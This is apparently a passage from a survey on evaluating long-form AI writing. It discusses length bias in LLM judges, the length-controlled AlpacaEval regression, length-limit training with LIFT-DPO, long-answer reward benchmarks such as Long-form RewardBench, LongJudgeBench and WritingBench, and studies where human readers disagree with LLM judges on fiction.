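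The benchmark table on Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* covers coding, science, search and office work, but not long-form writing. The page describes a model that can work on a project for days and coordinate hundreds of other agents. Such a system can assemble a long report from many separate answers, so the length limit on a single answer matters less. But the parts still have to agree with each other, which remained difficult even for the book-writing model Zierstek and colleagues trained.

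## How length distorts the judging of answers

Most quality scores for long writing come from LLM judges, which can give too much credit for length or miss errors deep inside a text. Any finding about length and quality therefore depends on the judge used. The best-known correction for length was designed for short chat answers.

### Removing length from the win rate

AlpacaEval consists of 805 requests. The model under test and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer each one, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fitted a regression that predicts the judge's choice:

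P(judge prefers the model) = σ( m + φ · tanh( (L − L₀) / s ) + ψ · γ )

Here m is the model's general advantage over the baseline. L and L₀ are the lengths of the two answers, s is the standard deviation of the difference between them, and φ measures how strongly that difference affects the judge. In the last term, γ is the prompt's difficulty and ψ is how much that difficulty matters to this model. Tanh rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends, so each additional word has less effect than the one before. To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers drop the middle term and average the resulting predictions over all the prompts.

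Suppose m is −0.4, φ is 1 and the prompt term is zero. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, tanh gives 0.76 and the predicted chance of winning is σ(0.36), or 59%. Without the length term, it is σ(−0.4), or 40%. According to the regression, the judge would usually choose this model's answer, but only because it is longer.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. The table shows win rates with the concise, standard and detailed prompts.

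| Model | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% / 50.0% / 64.3% | 41.9% / 50.0% / 51.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7% / 18.3% / 24.6% | 23.0% / 23.7% / 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% / 15.7% / 24.4% | 18.2% / 25.3% / 30.3% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt could raise GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate against its own standard answers from 50% to 64%. Correcting for length almost eliminated this gain, but Claude 2.1 could still gain five points by giving more detail. Some of the remaining differences may be deserved, since a very concise answer can leave out useful information.

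The correction also changed the ranking. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Several open models that had been through preference training fell eight places. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Arena, a ranking based on user votes, increased from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value for this increase was 0.07, so it could be due to chance.

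A developer can also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to length, so the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

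### When the extra length is useful

The regression doesn't distinguish between the reasons a judge might prefer longer answers. Suppose a model knows a lot of history, so its answers to history questions are both longer and better. The regression estimates φ separately for each model from differences like these between its answers, so φ can include the effect of the model's knowledge, and correcting for length then removes that effect too.

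Short answers raise the opposite problem. Correcting for length raised Claude 2's win rate from 17.2% to 28.2%, but the extra 11 points are an estimate of how the judge would have rated longer answers that Claude 2 never wrote. Such an estimate is even less useful when the user asks for a particular length.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides the win rate into desirability (qualities such as correctness and consistency) and information mass (the amount of information in an answer). In controlled experiments, length affected the judges' choices through information mass. A judge may be right to prefer informative answers, though users do not always need more information.

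Padding an answer doesn't fully separate length from quality, because the result depends on what is added. *Judging the Judges* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own test, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the filler.

People often prefer longer answers too, so another approach is to compare a judge's preference for length with theirs. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of LLM judges, GPT-4o-mini preferred longer answers more than people did by 11.3 points, and Llama-3.3-70B did by 9.9. In the experiments with medical and scientific rubrics, training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge also lengthened answers most. Two small judges favoured length slightly less than people did, but a judge with little length bias can still be a poor judge. When the researchers left out the three least valid judges, the average bias rose from 4.7 points to 6.5.

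The bias also varies by task. *DeepRepoQA* (2026) compared LLM and human scores for answers to questions about code. The gap between the two scores correlated with length at only 0.18.

### Putting the length limit in the request

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), by researchers from Meta and New York University, argues that many requests don't make clear how long the answer should be. A question about a tennis player, for example, could call for two sentences or several pages. The researchers therefore added a maximum word count to 802 AlpacaEval requests.

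For each request, three strong models first answered without a length limit. The shortest of their answers became the baseline, and its length became the limit. A tested model automatically loses if its answer exceeds the limit, even by one word. Otherwise, an LLM judge that isn't shown the limit compares the answer with the baseline.

GPT-4 Turbo broke the length limit 49.3% of the time and won 29.2% of comparisons, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct broke it 10.2% of the time and won 38.5%. Among answers within the limit, however, GPT-4 Turbo won about 58% and Llama about 43%. Llama's higher overall win rate therefore comes from following the limit more often, which can't be seen from the overall win rate alone.

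The method doesn't remove the judge's length bias entirely. The baseline is exactly at the length limit, so valid answers can be shorter than it but not longer. A judge that favours length would still reward a model for using the full word limit.

The researchers also trained models to follow limits, using a method called LIFT-DPO. Suppose a preference pair has a preferred answer of 300 words and a rejected one of 200. The method turns it into two new pairs:

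- With a limit of 310 words, both answers are acceptable and the longer one remains the preferred answer.
- With a limit somewhere between 200 and 300 words, the longer answer breaks the limit and becomes the rejected one.

If the preferred answer was already the shorter one, it stays preferred in both new pairs. The original data had 1,894 pairs in which the longer answer was preferred and 1,083 in which the shorter one was. (The paper says 1,083 pairs were reversed, but by its own rule the number should be 1,894.) The model was then trained with DPO on the original and new pairs.

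| Llama-2-70B, trained from the pretrained model | Limit broken | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.8% | 4.6% |
| DPO with length term | 45.0% | 7.7% |
| LIFT-DPO | 7.1% | 13.6% |

Park and colleagues' length term favours short answers whatever the user asks for, while LIFT-DPO teaches the model to respond to the stated length limit. When the researchers cut the limits to as little as a tenth of their original size, models trained with LIFT-DPO broke fewer than 10% of them, while models trained with ordinary DPO broke nearly all of the smallest ones.

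Much of the higher win rate comes from fewer automatic losses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already followed most limits, won 25.1% of comparisons after DPO and 25.6% after LIFT-DPO. On the ordinary AlpacaEval requests, the length-controlled win rate rose for three of the four models and fell from 23.3% to 20.5% for the fourth.

The researchers also tested the length-controlled win rate with their model and moved it between 23% and 29% by changing only the length limit in the prompt. They take this as evidence that developers can still manipulate the measure, although part of the difference may be because very short answers were worse.

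They tested only maximum lengths, but long writing usually needs a minimum. A model can meet a minimum by repeating itself, and the judge would then have to notice the repetition.

### Long-form RewardBench

The tests above use answers of a few hundred words. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models and LLM judges on longer answers, averaging about 3,000 tokens. It covers five tasks: answering open questions, answering from retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. The writing requests come from LongWriter-6k.

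In the first four tasks, a model has to rank one preferred answer above three rejected ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The reasoning task has only one rejected answer. The table shows some of the results as percentages, alongside scores on RewardBench2, which has much shorter answers.

| Model | All five tasks | Writing | RewardBench2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B (reward model) | 74.9 | 78.6 | 74.9 |
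| GPT-4.1 (LLM judge) | 74.6 | 78.1 | 72.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 (LLM judge) | 74.4 | 79.4 | 76.5 |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1-70B after SFT (reward model) | 73.9 | 83.1 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4o (LLM judge) | 60.9 | 56.9 | 64.9 |

A reward model with 3 billion parameters did as well as much larger LLM judges. Huang and colleagues conclude that models are significantly worse at judging long answers than short ones, but the leading models score about the same on the long-answer benchmark as on the short-answer one. The benchmarks also differ in their tasks and how they were built, so comparing them is weak evidence about the effect of length.

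A bigger problem is that, outside the reasoning task, the benchmark measures agreement with other LLM judges. GPT-4o wrote the criteria and scored the texts to determine the correct answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked them. Even GPT-4o chose the correct answer only 57% of the time when it had to pick the best of four texts in the writing task, although its own scores had helped determine those answers. The preferred writing answers averaged 2,779 tokens, a third more than the 2,090 for the others. The extra length may reflect useful detail, but it gives an advantage to any model that simply favours length.

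### Errors in the middle of a text

Huang and colleagues also ran a more controlled test. Gemini 2.5 answered 100 requests with texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The researchers inserted a false or harmful statement into one copy of each answer and a correct or harmless one at the same point in another. A judge should prefer the second copy. Since the two are otherwise identical, differences in writing or length can't explain a wrong choice.

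GPT-4o usually found the error in answers of 1,000 or 2,000 tokens, but its accuracy generally fell as the answers got longer. It did worst when the error was in the middle of the answer. A Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters was much less affected by length and did best when the error was near the end.

The test included only these two models, so the difference may not hold for reward models and LLM judges in general. But the result shows how a score for a whole text can fail in training. If the judge misses a false date in the middle of an 8,000-token history, the model being trained gets no penalty for it.

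In another experiment, the researchers trained reward models and LLM judges on answers of different lengths. The reward models did about equally well regardless of the length they were trained on, while the LLM judges did better when trained on longer answers. This is mildly reassuring about LongWriter, which may have used a reward model trained on short replies to choose its preference pairs, though the benchmark's labels again came from LLM judges.

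### Comparing judges with experts

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, criticise Long-form RewardBench for this circularity. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, uses expert judgements of research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing and other texts, which average 9,250 tokens.

The study tested eight judges, with and without rubrics or reference texts. The average accuracy was 56%, and the best combination reached 67%. On creative writing, the average was 58%. If there were no ties, random guessing between two texts would be right half the time. The scores count refusals and texts too long for the judge as errors, so they don't measure judgement alone.

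The effect of length on judging accuracy depended on the type of text. The researchers divided each dataset into four groups by length and tested four of the stronger judges. Accuracy generally fell with length on scientific surveys, long chains of reasoning and one of the two sets of research reports. Creative writing showed no such drop, and some judges did better on the longer texts. The groups contained different texts, so some may have been easier to judge for reasons other than length.

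A long report can mislead a judge. In one example, a user wanted to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The answer had about 12,000 tokens, but most of it covered general software settings, and only a few sentences addressed the uncertain orientation. The judge, Qwen3-Max, gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

Some judges' choices also depended on the order of the texts. When the researchers swapped the order, GPT-4o-mini picked the same position again in 78.7% of creative-writing pairs, compared with 10.6% for Kimi-K2.6. Averaging the results from both orders cancels this preference, but if a judge chooses by position, its choices provide almost no information about the texts.

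### How WritingBench scores a text

LongBench-Write uses the same six quality criteria for every request. *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to write five criteria for each request. A legal opinion might be judged on whether it cites the right clauses, and a children's story on whether its language is simple. A critic model based on Qwen2.5-7B scores the text from 1 to 10 on each criterion, and the text's overall score is the average.

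Five annotators with linguistic training compared pairs of answers to 300 requests to check the method. The critic agreed with them 83% of the time. When given criteria specific to each request, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the annotators 87% of the time and ChatGPT-4o 79%. These rates fell to 65% and 69% when the models used one fixed set of criteria for all requests, so request-specific criteria seem to help.

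This doesn't establish that the critic can judge very long texts. Most of the models tested wrote no more than about 3,000 tokens. The researchers also acknowledge that their method is less precise for complex length requirements, such as a word count for each section. The two answers in each pair came from different models, and a large difference in quality would have made some comparisons easy.

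The critic learned from scores given by other language models. *LongWriter-Zero* describes the critic's 50,000 training examples as human-annotated, but Wu and colleagues say they used language models to collect them. For the conference version of *WritingBench*, they trained a new critic on about 155,000 examples scored by Claude 3.7. This new critic agreed with people 84% of the time.

The new version of the benchmark is much stricter. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 7.43 to 5.64, LongWriter's from 7.91 to 6.27 and DeepSeek-R1's from 8.55 to 7.70. The benchmark also shrank from 1,239 requests to 1,000, but that alone is unlikely to explain such large drops. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same version. SuperWriter's starting score of 7.43 matches Qwen2.5-7B's score on the older version.

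### Where readers disagree with LLM judges

Recent studies of fiction found large differences between LLM judges and human readers. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), an LLM judge and seven people compared stories by models that reason before answering with stories by models that don't. The judge chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, while the readers gave those stories only 55% of their votes.

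The judge and the readers disagreed most clearly about DeepSeek's models. The judge preferred the reasoning model in 19 of 20 pairs, but that model got only 43% of the readers' votes. The readers also differed from each other, individually preferring reasoning models between 37% and 80% of the time. With so few readers, the average could easily change if others took part.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stories by people and language models. Human evaluators found no significant difference on nine of 11 measures and preferred the models' stories on the other two, authenticity and elaboration. An LLM judge strongly favoured the models' stories overall. It gave every model-written story full marks on six measures, including originality and creativity, so those scores couldn't help a developer choose between two models.

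Judgments also depend on the reader's expertise. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 trained writers and three language models imitate 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked from examples in the prompt, expert judges preferred the human writing in 82.7% of comparisons. After the models were fine-tuned on the authors' complete works, the experts preferred the AI writing 62% of the time. Non-expert judges preferred the AI writing in both cases. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) describes a similar split in earlier research, in which ordinary readers often preferred AI texts and experts tended to favour human ones.

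An LLM judge can therefore agree with ordinary readers and still disagree with experts. Neither group's judgments establish how well models write long texts, because people in these studies usually read much shorter ones. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), for example, had experts and general readers compare excerpts, and notes that a model could produce excellent excerpts without being able to sustain a plot over thousands of words.
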